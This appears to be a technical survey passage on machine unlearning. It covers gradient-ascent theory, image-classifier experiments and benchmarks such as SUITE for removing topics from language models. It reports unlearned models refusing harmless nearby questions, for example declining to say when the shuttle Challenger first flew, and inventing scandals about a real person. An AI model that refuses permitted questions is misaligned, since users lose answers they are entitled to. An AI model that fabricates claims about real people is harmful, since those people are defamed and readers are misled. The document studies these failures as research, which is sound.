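Taking the inner product with $x_f$ and with another point $x_q$ gives the change in each error:

$$r^{f}_{t+1}=(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)\,r^{f}_t,\qquad r^{q}_{t+1}=r^{q}_t+2\eta\langle x_q,x_f\rangle\,r^{f}_t .$$

The deleted point's error grows by a constant factor at every step, and the other point's error moves by an amount proportional to the overlap $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$. Adding up $T$ steps gives

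$$r^{q}_T-r^{q}_0=\frac{\langle x_q,x_f\rangle}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\Bigl[(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T-1\Bigr]r^{f}_0 .$$

If both vectors have length one, the step size is 0.05 and there are ten steps, the bracket is $1.1^{10}-1\approx1.59$. A point with overlap 0.9 then shifts by 1.43 times the deleted point's initial error, compared with 0.16 times for a point with overlap 0.1.

The loss depends on the square of the error. If the targets contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss in excess of the retrained model's is about

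$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2\left(\frac{(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T-1}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\right)^{2}\sigma^2 .$$

The remaining terms shrink as the training set grows, because the errors at two different points become almost uncorrelated and deleting one point hardly changes the retrained solution. In the example, the excess is $2.06\sigma^2$ at overlap 0.9 and $0.025\sigma^2$ at overlap 0.1, a ratio of 81. The retrained model's expected loss is about $\sigma^2$, so GA triples the loss on the similar point and raises it by 2.5% on the dissimilar one.

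The ratio of 81 stays the same however long GA runs, but the damage keeps growing. After 20 steps, the loss at overlap 0.1 has risen by a third, so stopping early matters for distant points as well as near ones.

Random labels spread in a similar way. Dolgova and Stich analyse logistic regression, where the logit $z=x^\top\theta$ determines the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$ of one of two labels. Every update is a combination of the deleted inputs, so it can only change the logit of $x_q$ through the part of $x_q$ that lies in their span. Let the rows of $X_F$ be the deleted inputs and $z^F$ their logits. Without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the parameters,

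$$z^{q}_T-z^{q}_0=\alpha_q^\top(z^{F}_T-z^{F}_0),\qquad \alpha_q=(X_FX_F^\top)^{-1}X_Fx_q .$$

For a single deleted point of length one, $\alpha_q$ equals the overlap. If random labels lower that point's logit from 4 to 0, a retained point with overlap 0.9 and the same initial logit drops to 0.4, and its confidence falls from 98% to 60%. With overlap 0.1, the retained point's confidence falls only to 97%.

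### What training on retained data cannot repair

Adding training on the retain set changes which points are damaged. The analysis assumes at least as many features as training examples, so the model can fit every retained point exactly. If training runs to convergence with vanishing weight decay, the logits of the retained points return to those of the retrained model. The logits of the deleted points settle at 0 because their random labels average one half.

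A new input can contain some of both. Write it as $x_q=X_R^\top v_R+X_F^\top v_F$, a weighted sum of retained and deleted inputs. If the retrained model is the smallest parameter vector that fits the retain set, the unlearned model's logit for $x_q$ is

$$\langle\theta_U,x_q\rangle=\langle\theta_{\text{retrain}},x_q\rangle-\langle\theta_{\text{retrain}},X_F^\top v_F\rangle .$$

In a linear model with two parameters, suppose the retained point is $(1,0)$, with logit 4, and the deleted point is $(0.9,0.436)$. The retrained model is $\theta=(4,0)$, which gives the deleted point a logit of 3.6. The unlearned model keeps the retained point's logit at 4 but sets the deleted point's to 0, which makes its second parameter $-8.26$. The two models therefore agree on the retained point, but they differ on a new input made of 0.2 times the retained point plus 0.8 times the deleted one. The retrained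 model gives this input a logit of 3.68 (98% confidence), and the unlearned model gives it 0.8 (69%).

The retained point has no second coordinate, so training on it cannot correct the second parameter, which the random labels determine instead. A model can therefore score perfectly on the retain set and still make large errors on new images similar to the deleted ones. In a deep network the features also change during unlearning, so the theorem can help locate damage but cannot predict how large it will be.

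### Half of the couches

For the main experiment, Dolgova and Stich trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes, and deleted half of the couch images. The retain set still contains the other 250, so a retrained model still learns to classify couches. It correctly classifies 47.4% of the deleted couch images, close to its 49.6% on couch images in the test set.

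The table gives averages over five runs. All columns except the gaps show accuracy in percent. Fine-tuning trains on the retain set without a forgetting term. SalUn uses random labels but updates only the weights that most affect the forget loss. The overall gap is the usual average gap over all four metrics, and the couch gap is the average distance from retraining across the three couch columns.

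| Method | Deleted couches | Retained couches | Test couches | All retained images | Overall gap | Couch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 99.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 98.6 | 7.7 | 24.3 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 99.6 | 6.6 | 21.9 |
| Random labels | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 94.6 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.0 | 95.2 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 21.2 | 15.0 |
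| SalUn | 67.2 | 81.2 | 43.0 | 94.3 | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| AMUN | 67.4 | 87.0 | 54.4 | 94.3 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 99.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

Influence unlearning and GA have the second- and third-best overall gaps but the two worst couch gaps. After GA, the model has 68.6% accuracy on the deleted couches and 66.6% on the retained ones, so GA has made the model worse at couches in general instead of removing what it learned from the 250 deleted images.

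The damage to retained couches barely changes overall retain accuracy because they make up only 250 of the 49,750 images in the retain set. GA loses 33.1 points on retained couches, or about 83 images, which lowers overall retain accuracy by 0.17 points. Influence unlearning loses 25 points on them, or about 63 images, which lowers it by 0.13 points. A model that got every retained couch wrong but otherwise matched the retrained model would score 99.4% on the retain set, the same as the best unlearning method in the table.

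Deleting 90% of the couches makes the problem worse, since only 50 remain. The retrained model recognises 98.8% of them, while the model produced by influence unlearning recognises 17.6%. Yet this method's overall gap is 2.9, almost as good as the best method's 2.7.

The size of these losses depends partly on how Dolgova and Stich chose settings. To avoid using the retrained model, they considered only settings that kept more than 90% accuracy on the retain set and more than 70% on the retained part of the affected class, then took the one with the lowest forget accuracy. This favors settings that forget more, even if accuracy on the affected class falls close to the 70% limit. Across couches and five other classes, GA's accuracy on the retained part of the affected class ended between 56.6% and 72.2%, while its overall retain accuracy stayed between 95.5% and 98.6%. Gentler GA settings would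 have reduced accuracy on the retained couches less, but also forgotten less. The 33-point figure is therefore less well established than the finding that the damage is concentrated near the deleted examples.

Influence unlearning was also much less consistent across classes than the couch result suggests. On oak trees, accuracy on the retained images fell to 0%. On apples, hamsters and roads, it stayed at 96% or higher, but forget accuracy also stayed above 95%, well above the retrained models' values.

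The results for random labels fit the theory less well. Fine-tuning alone lowers accuracy by 5.8 points on all retained images and 4.5 on retained couches, so random labels add a loss of only about 7 points on couches. Accuracy drops on retained couches but ends up slightly higher on test couches than after retraining, the reverse of what the theorem predicts. The theorem assumes convergence, but twenty epochs of training fall far short of that, and forgetting was incomplete. There are also only 100 test couches, and the random-label result varied by 6 points between runs.

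### Confidence by similarity

Dolgova and Stich also measured the probability of the correct label. They averaged the feature vectors of the deleted images, computed each other image's cosine similarity to that average, and sorted the images into bins by similarity. For a bin $B$, the confidence drop is

$$\Delta_{\text{conf}}(B)=\frac1{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\bigl[p_{\text{retrain}}(y\mid x)-p_{U}(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

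If the probability of an image's correct label falls from 0.95 to 0.55, accuracy does not change, but the image adds 0.40 to the sum for its bin. The drop in probability was largest in the bins most similar to the deleted examples, for both retained and test images, and accuracy fell in the same pattern. Both trends were steeper when 90% of the class was deleted.

This measure compares two models' confidence in the correct answer, whereas calibration is how well one model's confidence matches its accuracy. The measure can understate how much the models disagree. If confidence falls by 0.3 on one image in a bin and rises by 0.3 on another, the two changes cancel out in the bin's drop. An average of absolute differences would count both.

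### Better targets for the deleted images

According to the theory, the damage comes from the targets that unlearning sets for the deleted images. Random labels train the model to give a deleted couch image an arbitrary label, while a model retrained without the deleted images would often still classify it as a couch. The ideal target would be the retrained model's prediction, but obtaining it requires retraining.

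Local Teacher Distillation, Dolgova and Stich's method, approximates this prediction with a much smaller model:

1. Find the 1,000 retained images whose features are most similar to the average of the deleted images.
2. Train a small network, the teacher, on those images with their true labels.
3. Run the teacher on the deleted images and keep its three highest probabilities for each, rescaled to sum to one.
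4. Train the full model on the retain set with true labels and on the deleted images with the teacher's probabilities.

The teacher was not trained on the deleted couches, but it recognises 47.9% of them, close to the retrained model's 47.4%. It must be trained on nearby images to do this. A random sample of 1,000 retained images contains only about five couches, and a teacher trained on such a sample recognised 0.3% of the deleted ones. The resulting unlearned model recognised only 20.0%, far below the retrained model.

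A neighbourhood that is too small would also fail, because a teacher trained only on couches classifies every image as a couch. Dolgova and Stich choose the size without a retrained model by applying one GA step to a copy of the full model and checking which similarity bins lose the most accuracy.

Using the neighbours' labels directly, without a teacher, left forget accuracy at 67.1%. When Dolgova and Stich trained the teacher on the full model's features instead of on the images, forget accuracy stayed at 99.4%. That teacher recognised 98.5% of the deleted couches, because the full model had learned those features partly from the deleted images.

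On couches, the finished method reduced the overall gap to 2.4 and the couch gap to 4.9. It took 227 seconds, against 1,559 for retraining and about 2 for GA. It had the smallest overall gap for all five other classes. Its gap within the affected class was the smallest for three of those five and the second smallest for apples and roads. The classes need different amounts of forgetting, since the retrained model recognises 54.9% of the deleted shark images but 86.1% of the deleted road images.

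Its accuracy on new test images of couches is still 6.6 points below retraining, compared with 2.2 points on retained couch images. Across the six classes, it loses between 4.6 and 12.9 points on test images of the affected class, while overall test accuracy falls by at most 1.3 points. The theory predicts this pattern when retained examples recover but the targets for deleted examples are still imperfect.

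Dolgova and Stich's method had mixed results on another dataset, SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. They deleted nines and used a small vision transformer. After a 50% deletion, their method had the smallest overall gap. After a 90% deletion, its gap was 9.8, compared with 3.4 for AMUN, mainly because the membership attack classified 88.1% of the deleted images as unseen, against 56.2% for the retrained model. The method was still closest to retraining within the affected class, but confidence on the most similar test images remained too low.

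The method also needs access to the retain set, and a single average has to describe the deleted images reasonably well. Dolgova and Stich suggest using several clusters or teachers for a more varied forget set, but did not test this. Deletion requests from many unrelated people would probably produce such a set.

### Deleting a whole class

Deleting every couch would be easier in one respect, because no retained couches would need protection and the correct forget accuracy would be zero. *POUR* (2025) takes advantage of this by treating each class as one direction in the final features and projecting out the deleted class's direction.

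Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already reported in *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration* that deleting a whole class could improve accuracy on the remaining classes. For each remaining class, their method, UNSC, passes 256 images through the model and finds the main directions of the features at each layer. It then removes those directions from every unlearning update. An update orthogonal to an image's features has zero overlap with them, so by the linear result it doesn't change that image's prediction. UNSC also relabels each deleted image with the most likely other class according to the original model.

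The table shows test accuracy on the remaining classes, in percent, after the deletion of one class, or ten for CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Original | Retrained | UNSC | Gradient ascent | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 93.58 | 95.19 | 95.23 | 80.94 | 91.50 |
| SVHN | 95.52 | 95.56 | 95.74 | 75.11 | 75.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.10 | 93.22 | 92.77 | 88.53 | 82.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.36 | 75.77 | 76.16 | 36.55 | 24.58 |

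UNSC clearly avoids the damage that GA and random labels do. Its improvement over the original model is less surprising, because the task is easier with one fewer class. An image that the original model mistook for the deleted class must now get one of the remaining labels, which may be the right one. Retraining improves accuracy for the same reason. UNSC beats retraining on three of the four datasets, but by less than half a point each time.

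The difference was larger when Chen and colleagues deleted 50 classes from CIFAR-100, with 79.64% for UNSC and 76.80% for retraining. The retrained model had learned from only half the data, while the unlearned model started from features learned on all 100 classes. If that explains the advantage, the unlearned model still carries some influence from the deleted data, which matters for the later comparison of internal features. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) uses the same kind of projection but finds the directions from artificial images, so it needs no retained data.

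Deleting a whole class can also cause local damage. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) ranked retained CIFAR-10 test images by their similarity to the deleted class and found that the damage concentrated on the most similar ones.

In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 and then deleted the aquarium fish, leaving four other kinds of fish under the same label. GA reduced training accuracy to 70.5% on aquarium fish, 72.8% on the other fish and 91.3% on everything else. Another method, DELETE, reduced it to 0% on aquarium fish and 3.6% on the other fish. DELETE's average accuracy on the retain set was still about 94.5%, because the other fish make up only 4% of the retained images.

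Cheng and colleagues aim for the lowest possible accuracy on the deleted images and do not compare with retraining. A retrained model would probably still label many aquarium fish as fish, so aiming for the lowest accuracy creates some of the conflict with keeping the other fish. Their method first unlearns the deleted images while holding the loss on unrelated images steady, then repairs the related ones with projected updates. It reached 0% accuracy on aquarium fish and 98.2% on the other fish. This shows that a network can separate the two groups, but probably doesn't show that it ends up close to a retrained one.

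The null-space method UNSC is designed to protect only the other classes, so when half the couches are deleted, its updates could freely change predictions for the retained couches. Protecting those too would rule out most of the update directions they share with the deleted couches, so UNSC could do little to forget the deleted ones. It would also give every deleted couch a different label, although the retrained model still recognises nearly half of them as couches. Dolgova and Stich did not include UNSC in their comparison, so it is unknown how much damage it would cause.

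## Removing topics from language models: nearby knowledge lost and target knowledge left

Dolgova and Stich could list every couch image they wanted to delete, but nobody can write such a list for a topic in a language model. A developer who wants a model to forget the Challenger disaster can train it on a few hundred questions, yet the model should also fail to answer when the same facts are asked for in any other way. It should also keep all its other knowledge, of which the developer can again supply only a small sample.

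Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, describe removing a topic as an asymmetric generalization problem. The model must learn from the training questions to forget a small set of facts under any phrasing, while keeping its other knowledge. It has under-forgotten if a different question still retrieves the facts, and over-forgotten if it loses other knowledge. The training data determine how far the forgetting spreads. If every training question containing the word "Challenger" is one to forget, the model can lower its loss by failing on any question that contains it, and nothing in the data discourages that.

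### How SUITE tests both sides

Peleg and colleagues built a benchmark, SUITE, around four topics that pretrained models can already answer questions about: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts, each tested with three types of question. A direct question names the topic ("How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"). A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic. An indirect question leaves out the name, such as one asking how far into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred. Only direct and reverse questions appear in training. Every question has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. Different language models wrote the training and test versions so that a method cannot succeed by learning one model's style.

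A fact counts as forgotten only if none of its test questions reveals it. This rule is strict because each fact has at least 45 questions. If a model had an independent 2% chance of revealing a fact on each of 45 questions, the chance of at least one leak would be $1-0.98^{45}$, or about 60%, while the average leak rate over questions would be 2%.

SUITE tests retained knowledge with questions in 16 tiers of decreasing similarity to the topic. Tier 0 contains other facts about the same subject, such as the year of the shuttle Challenger's first flight. Higher tiers cover the Columbia disaster, then other space missions and more distant subjects. Syntactic questions copy the form of a forget question but ask about something unrelated, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Lexical questions reuse a word in another context, such as the depth of the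 Challenger Deep. SUITE also has general-knowledge questions. Training uses about half the questions in tiers 0 to 10, and tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test. The retained score is a plain average over all these questions.

An earlier benchmark, RippleBench (2025), reported accuracy losses by distance from the target knowledge, but Peleg and colleagues say it left unclear how much the forget and retain questions overlapped.

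### What a narrower question list misses

Peleg and colleagues made a cut-down training set, modelled on an older benchmark, to see what the extra questions add. Its forget questions are all direct, and its retained questions come from tiers 1 to 5. They then unlearned the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with either the cut-down set or the full SUITE training set.

The table includes gradient difference and NPO, both with retain terms, and four other methods. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on forget texts in a random direction. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea", and JensUn++ is its successor. "Facts left" is the percentage of the 25 facts that the model still reveals.

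| Method | Narrow set: facts left, direct questions | Narrow set: facts left, all questions | Narrow set: retained accuracy | SUITE: facts left, all questions | SUITE: retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 100 | 51.1 | 100 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 | 23.8 | 4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 40.8 | 12 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 39.5 | 36 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 46.9 | 100 | 49.8 |
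| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 45.7 | 0 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 47.1 | 0 | 50.5 |

Reverse and indirect questions show that three of the six methods trained on the narrow set, NPO, PDU and RMU, left nearly all the target knowledge in the model. All six seem to work when tested only with direct questions. The RMU model, for example, gives only 4% of the facts in answer to direct questions, but it still names the topic when given any of them.

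The narrow list is just as misleading about retained knowledge. NPO raised accuracy from 27.7% to 76.5% on the tier 1 to 5 questions it had trained on, but lowered it from 36.0% to 20.8% on different questions from the same tiers. The damage was worst at tier 0, which the narrow list leaves out. The original model got 44% of those questions right, the NPO model 16% and the PDU model 12%, while the models from the other four methods got none right. When asked when the shuttle Challenger first flew, the JensUn++ model replied that it could not verify the information.

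The damage depends on spelling as well as subject. Peleg and colleagues asked each narrowly trained model ten harmless questions containing "Challenger". The RMU model produced gibberish on all ten, but gave plausible, though often wrong, answers when the word was in lowercase. In the image experiments, damage concentrated on pictures with similar features. In language models, a shared token can apparently make text about a muscle car similar enough to text about a space disaster to be damaged too.

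Training on SUITE greatly improved forgetting for every method except RMU, and improved retained accuracy for every method except NPO. Some of this advantage comes from testing on the same kinds of questions used in training, though the indirect questions and distant tiers were new to the models.

### Training a model to refuse

JensUn++ trains the model to answer questions from the forget set with a fixed refusal. To choose the refusal, Peleg and colleagues asked each model about things it could not know, such as the currency of an invented country, and added "Unfortunately," to the start of its usual reply. For Llama, the refusal is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

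The losses use the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$. With $m=\frac12(p+q)$,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

It lies between 0 and $\log 2$, so the forget loss cannot run away as it does in gradient ascent. With $\pi$ for the current model and $\pi_0$ for the original, the retain loss is

$$L_r=\mathbb{E}_{R}\Bigl[\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{JS}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

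The weights $w_t$ give the first token half the total weight, because a wrong first token usually spoils the rest of the answer. Like the divergence term that Maini and colleagues tested, this loss compares whole distributions rather than only the probability of the reference answer.

For a forget question, the method samples a number $i$ and shows the model the first $i$ tokens of the old answer followed by the refusal. Half the time $i=0$. Otherwise its probability is proportional to $1/i$, so for a three-token answer the chances of showing one, two or three tokens are 27%, 14% and 9%. If $\tilde y$ is the mixed sequence, the forget loss is

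$$L_f=\mathbb{E}_{F}\,\mathbb{E}_i\Bigl[\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{JS}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x,\tilde y_{<t}),\,\delta_{s_t}\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\delta_{s_t}$ puts all its probability on the target token $s_t$. At every position inside the old answer, the target is the first word of the refusal. The model therefore learns to break off and refuse even after it has begun to answer.

Without this step, the training loss fell below $10^{-6}$, but the model still revealed 48% of the facts because it had learned little more than to start with a refusal.

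To balance forgetting and retaining, the method also rescales the forget loss during training so that its gradient stays comparable in size with the retain gradient. For the same purpose, it pairs each retained question with a forget question of the same format, so that the format does not indicate which to refuse. Pairing helps other methods too. It reduced the share of Challenger facts left after unlearning from 40% to 4% for gradient difference and from 72% to 36% for PDU.

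### Several topics, in turn or together

Peleg and colleagues chose each method's settings using its scores on the Challenger topic, so the single-topic results probably look somewhat too good. The other three topics are a better test. The next table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after unlearning the four topics one after another, as percentages averaged over topics. Gibberish is the share of answers to forget questions that a language model judged to be nonsense, and MMLU is a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

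| Method | Facts left | Gibberish | All retained questions | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.0 | 0.4 | 53.2 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| Gradient difference | 38.0 | 84.1 | 47.4 | 17.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 | 57.2 |
| NPO | 29.0 | 25.3 | 43.3 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 45.4 | 58.2 |
| PDU | 33.0 | 79.6 | 51.8 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 56.4 | 58.5 |
| JensUn | 14.0 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
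| JensUn++ | 3.0 | 0.0 | 51.6 | 38.7 | 40.1 | 54.6 | 57.8 |

NPO lost 45% of the original model's accuracy on tier 0, 27% on tiers 1 to 10 and 21% on tiers 11 to 15, while its MMLU score rose slightly. Gradient difference lost 61% on tier 0, but only 12% on tiers 1 to 10 and 18% on tiers 11 to 15. It probably did less damage on the nearer tiers 1 to 10 than on tiers 11 to 15 because the retain term trained the model on other questions from tiers 1 to 10.

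JensUn++ failed to remove three of the 100 facts, all about the Spears conservatorship. On tier 0 it answered four fewer questions correctly than the original model out of 75, though 75 questions are too few for fine distinctions. With Ministral-3-3B the drop was larger, at seven questions. On that model JensUn removed nearly as many facts as JensUn++, leaving 4% compared with 3%, but JensUn++ had better retained accuracy (50.1% against 47.9%) and gave readable refusals.

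Gibberish and fluent fabrications are themselves side effects of unlearning. When asked about the incident that came to define Spears's crisis in 2007, the models unlearned with NPO and gradient difference each output a different scandal. Such a fabrication can be defamatory when it is about a real person.

When used to remove all four topics at once, JensUn++ left 0% to 10% of the facts across three models, compared with 4% to 20% for the next best method. Accuracy on retained knowledge changed by between −1.8 and +0.6 points. Peleg and colleagues also tested both the sequential and the joint models with questions in French or Spanish, role-play and other tricks, but these recovered little more than ordinary questions did.

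Peleg and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on the retained training questions, which contain none of the forgotten facts. Afterwards, the JensUn++ models revealed more of those facts than before (11%, 23% and 12%), as did the JensUn models (18%, 45% and 20%). Some of the knowledge must therefore have remained in the models despite their refusals.

These comparisons all use the original model as the standard because retraining without every text about the Challenger disaster is not feasible. A model retrained that way would presumably also know less about the shuttle Challenger, since many articles cover both. The tier 0 losses are therefore an upper estimate of collateral forgetting if the retrained model is the standard. A developer who wants the model to keep answering the tier 0 questions may reasonably prefer to compare with the original.

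### Knowledge holes outside the benchmarks

SUITE's designers chose the categories of its retained questions in advance. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched more widely for failures. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question whose answer does not depend on the forgotten texts, and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

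One of the two methods for generating questions produced adjacent questions. A language model took keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless questions about them. For example, if a text in the forget set explains how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, an adjacent question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. These questions do not depend on which unlearned model will answer them.

Ko and colleagues call the other questions latent and found them with reinforcement learning. They trained a model to write questions and gave it higher rewards for worse answers from the unlearned model, up to a maximum of 10 for gibberish. Extra rewards encouraged varied questions. They kept only questions that earned the maximum, then removed invalid ones, near-duplicates and any whose answer the forget set might support.

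The next table shows how many answers a language-model judge gave the lowest quality score, 1 out of 10. RMU removed biological-hazard knowledge from Zephyr-7B. The other three methods removed harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons from Mistral-7B. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on retained data and on random, mismatched answers. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions, also scored out of 10.

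| Method | Adjacent questions scoring 1 | Latent questions scoring 1 | MMLU, before → after | MT-Bench, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.2% | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| Gradient ascent with KL retain term | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.6% | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| NPO with retain term | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.6% | 6.70 → 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% | 7.26 → 6.96 |

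The original models gave answers this poor to none of the adjacent questions and at most 1% of the latent ones. The 98.7% figure represents 74 of 75 questions that Ko and colleagues had selected because the RMU model failed on them. It shows that a search can find such questions, but not how often an ordinary user would meet one. The adjacent results are better evidence of frequency, since nobody chose those questions for their difficulty. Between a third and three quarters of the unlearned models' answers to them were close to useless.

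The claim that standard benchmarks miss the damage holds best for RMU, whose scores barely moved. The other three methods also left MMLU scores almost unchanged, but their MT-Bench scores fell by 10% to 24%. The two results probably differ because MMLU only requires choosing an option, which a model may still do after losing the ability to write a coherent paragraph. Scores on TruthfulQA, another common benchmark, improved for these methods, but they had used its questions as their retain set.

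Ko and colleagues compare the unlearned models only with the original models, not with retrained ones. This matters less for gibberish than for lost facts, because no retrained model would answer a harmless question with gibberish. But a score of 1 could mean either that a model has lost the knowledge or that it can no longer express it.

Attempts to repair the LLMU model suggest that much of the target knowledge is still there. Fine-tuning it on the failed questions, with a loss that pulled its answers towards the original model's, removed the adjacent failures, but 90% of its answers to the forgotten prompts were harmful again, up from zero. With ordinary training instead, only 10% were harmful, but 65.5% of the questions produced by a new search got the lowest score.

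They also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again from the start. Over three rounds, the share of adjacent questions scoring 1 went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. Each new search still found new latent questions on which at least 87% of answers scored 1.

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence, mainly from text-based probes, of the same problem in models that also process images.

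### Related texts that still look familiar

For the forgotten side, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, tested the metrics themselves. Their premise is that a developer who removes a novel for copyright reasons also wants to remove what the model learned from it, so a metric that reports success on the novel's sentences should report similar success on fan fiction. They generate such related texts automatically:

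1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set.
2. Have the model continue a sentence from the forget set, then rephrase the result repeatedly. Each round favours words that the fine-tuned copy finds likely and pushes the sentence's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, away from those of the forget set.
3. Keep the sentence if it is fluent, if fine-tuning clearly raised its likelihood, and if its embedding is at least 1.5 times as far from its nearest forget-set neighbours as forget-set sentences typically are from theirs.

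The second condition in step 3 is meant to show that the sentence draws on the forget set, since learning that set made the sentence more likely. The method never uses the unlearned model, so it picks sentences without regard to whether unlearning failed on them.

Jia and colleagues used NPO and RMU to unlearn a recent fantasy novel, a set of toxic comments and a biological-weapons dataset from Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B. They scored each of the 18 unlearned models with seven metrics. The first four are the plain likelihood of a sentence and three membership-inference scores (zlib ratio, Min-K% and Min-K%++). The fifth, a memorization metric, searches for a prompt that makes the model reproduce a sentence. The sixth, orthogonalization, estimates the parameter change from unlearning and reverses it. The seventh, the logit lens, reads predictions from an earlier layer, in case only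 the last layers suppress the text.

A metric counts as inconsistent when its averages on the forget set and on the generated sentences differ by more than half a pooled standard deviation. Metrics were inconsistent in 77 of 126 cases (61.1%). In 68 of those, the generated sentences looked less forgotten than the forget set. In the other nine they looked more forgotten, and eight of the nine came from the zlib ratio. Inconsistency varied widely with the data, occurring in 38 of 42 cases for the novel, 22 of 42 for the weapons data and 17 of 42 for the toxic comments.

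Whether the gap consists of leftover knowledge is less certain. A language model wrote the sentences, and models tend to assign high probability to fluent machine-written text whether or not they were trained on the novel. Scoring the same sentences with a model retrained without the novel would separate the two explanations. Jia and colleagues rule this comparison out as too expensive, but in their experiment on the novel they had added the book by fine-tuning, so they could have repeated the fine-tuning without it. As they argue, their results show that the metrics are very sensitive to distance from the forget set, but without that comparison the results don't show how much of the novel remains in the model.

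Question lists can also miss most of the facts a model is supposed to forget. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, examined MUSE, a benchmark in which models forget news articles or Harry Potter books. They used software to extract facts from the texts as triples, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). MUSE's questions covered 0.8% of the facts in the news articles to be forgotten and 7.1% of those in the books.

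Jiang and colleagues also found that 31.7% of the news facts and 33.7% of the book facts appeared in the retain set too. A retrained model would know these facts, so an unlearned model should not lose points for stating them. Counting them raised the measured ROUGE on forgotten knowledge from 19.7% to 26.1%, which made unlearning look less successful than it was. They removed only triples that matched exactly, so their estimate probably misses facts that the retain set states differently.

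### Facts that imply one another

Even after every duplicate is removed, it is unclear what to forget, because a model may be able to infer a deleted fact from others. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retains the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley.

They define deep unlearning in terms of the model's confidence in each fact, after calibration. Let $u(e)$ be its confidence in the target fact $e$ after unlearning. A supporting path $P$ is a chain of other facts that together imply $e$. Since an inference needs every link, a path is only as strong as its weakest one. Deep unlearning with threshold $\gamma$ requires

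$$u(e)\le\gamma\quad\text{and}\quad \min_{t\in P}u(t)\le\gamma\ \text{ for every supporting path } P .$$

Ordinary unlearning only requires the first condition.

Suppose a woman called Lena asks a company to remove the fact that she had cancer from its model. The model also holds, with confidence 0.9, that she was a patient of Dr Osei and, with confidence 0.6, that Dr Osei treats only cancer. Together, these two facts imply the diagnosis. With $\gamma=0.5$, lowering the model's confidence in the diagnosis to 0.1 is not enough, because the path through the two supporting facts still has strength 0.6. The model also has to forget one of those facts. But Dr Osei's hospital wants patients to be able to find out what she treats, and a newspaper wants to keep its interview in which Lena praised her doctor by name. Either the hospital or the newspaper will lose out, although neither published the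 diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues choose which facts to delete by solving a minimum-cut problem. They weight each supporting fact by the model's confidence in it and delete the set with the lowest total weight that breaks all the paths they found. In the example, this deletes Dr Osei's specialty, which has a weight of 0.6, rather than Lena's choice of doctor, which has a weight of 0.9. But the specialty may matter to hundreds of other patients, while Lena's choice of doctor concerns very few people. The model's confidence in a fact is a poor guide to how much anyone needs it. Each further path that shares no facts with this one would require at least one more deletion.

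The cut also removes only the paths that the search finds. To find more, Wang and colleagues look for related entities in both the model's answers and its intermediate layers, then check whether each chain supports the target. They tested the approach with Harry Potter facts on two models of about 30 billion parameters. They report that it produced much deeper forgetting than deleting the target fact alone, and reduced utility less than deleting every supporting fact.

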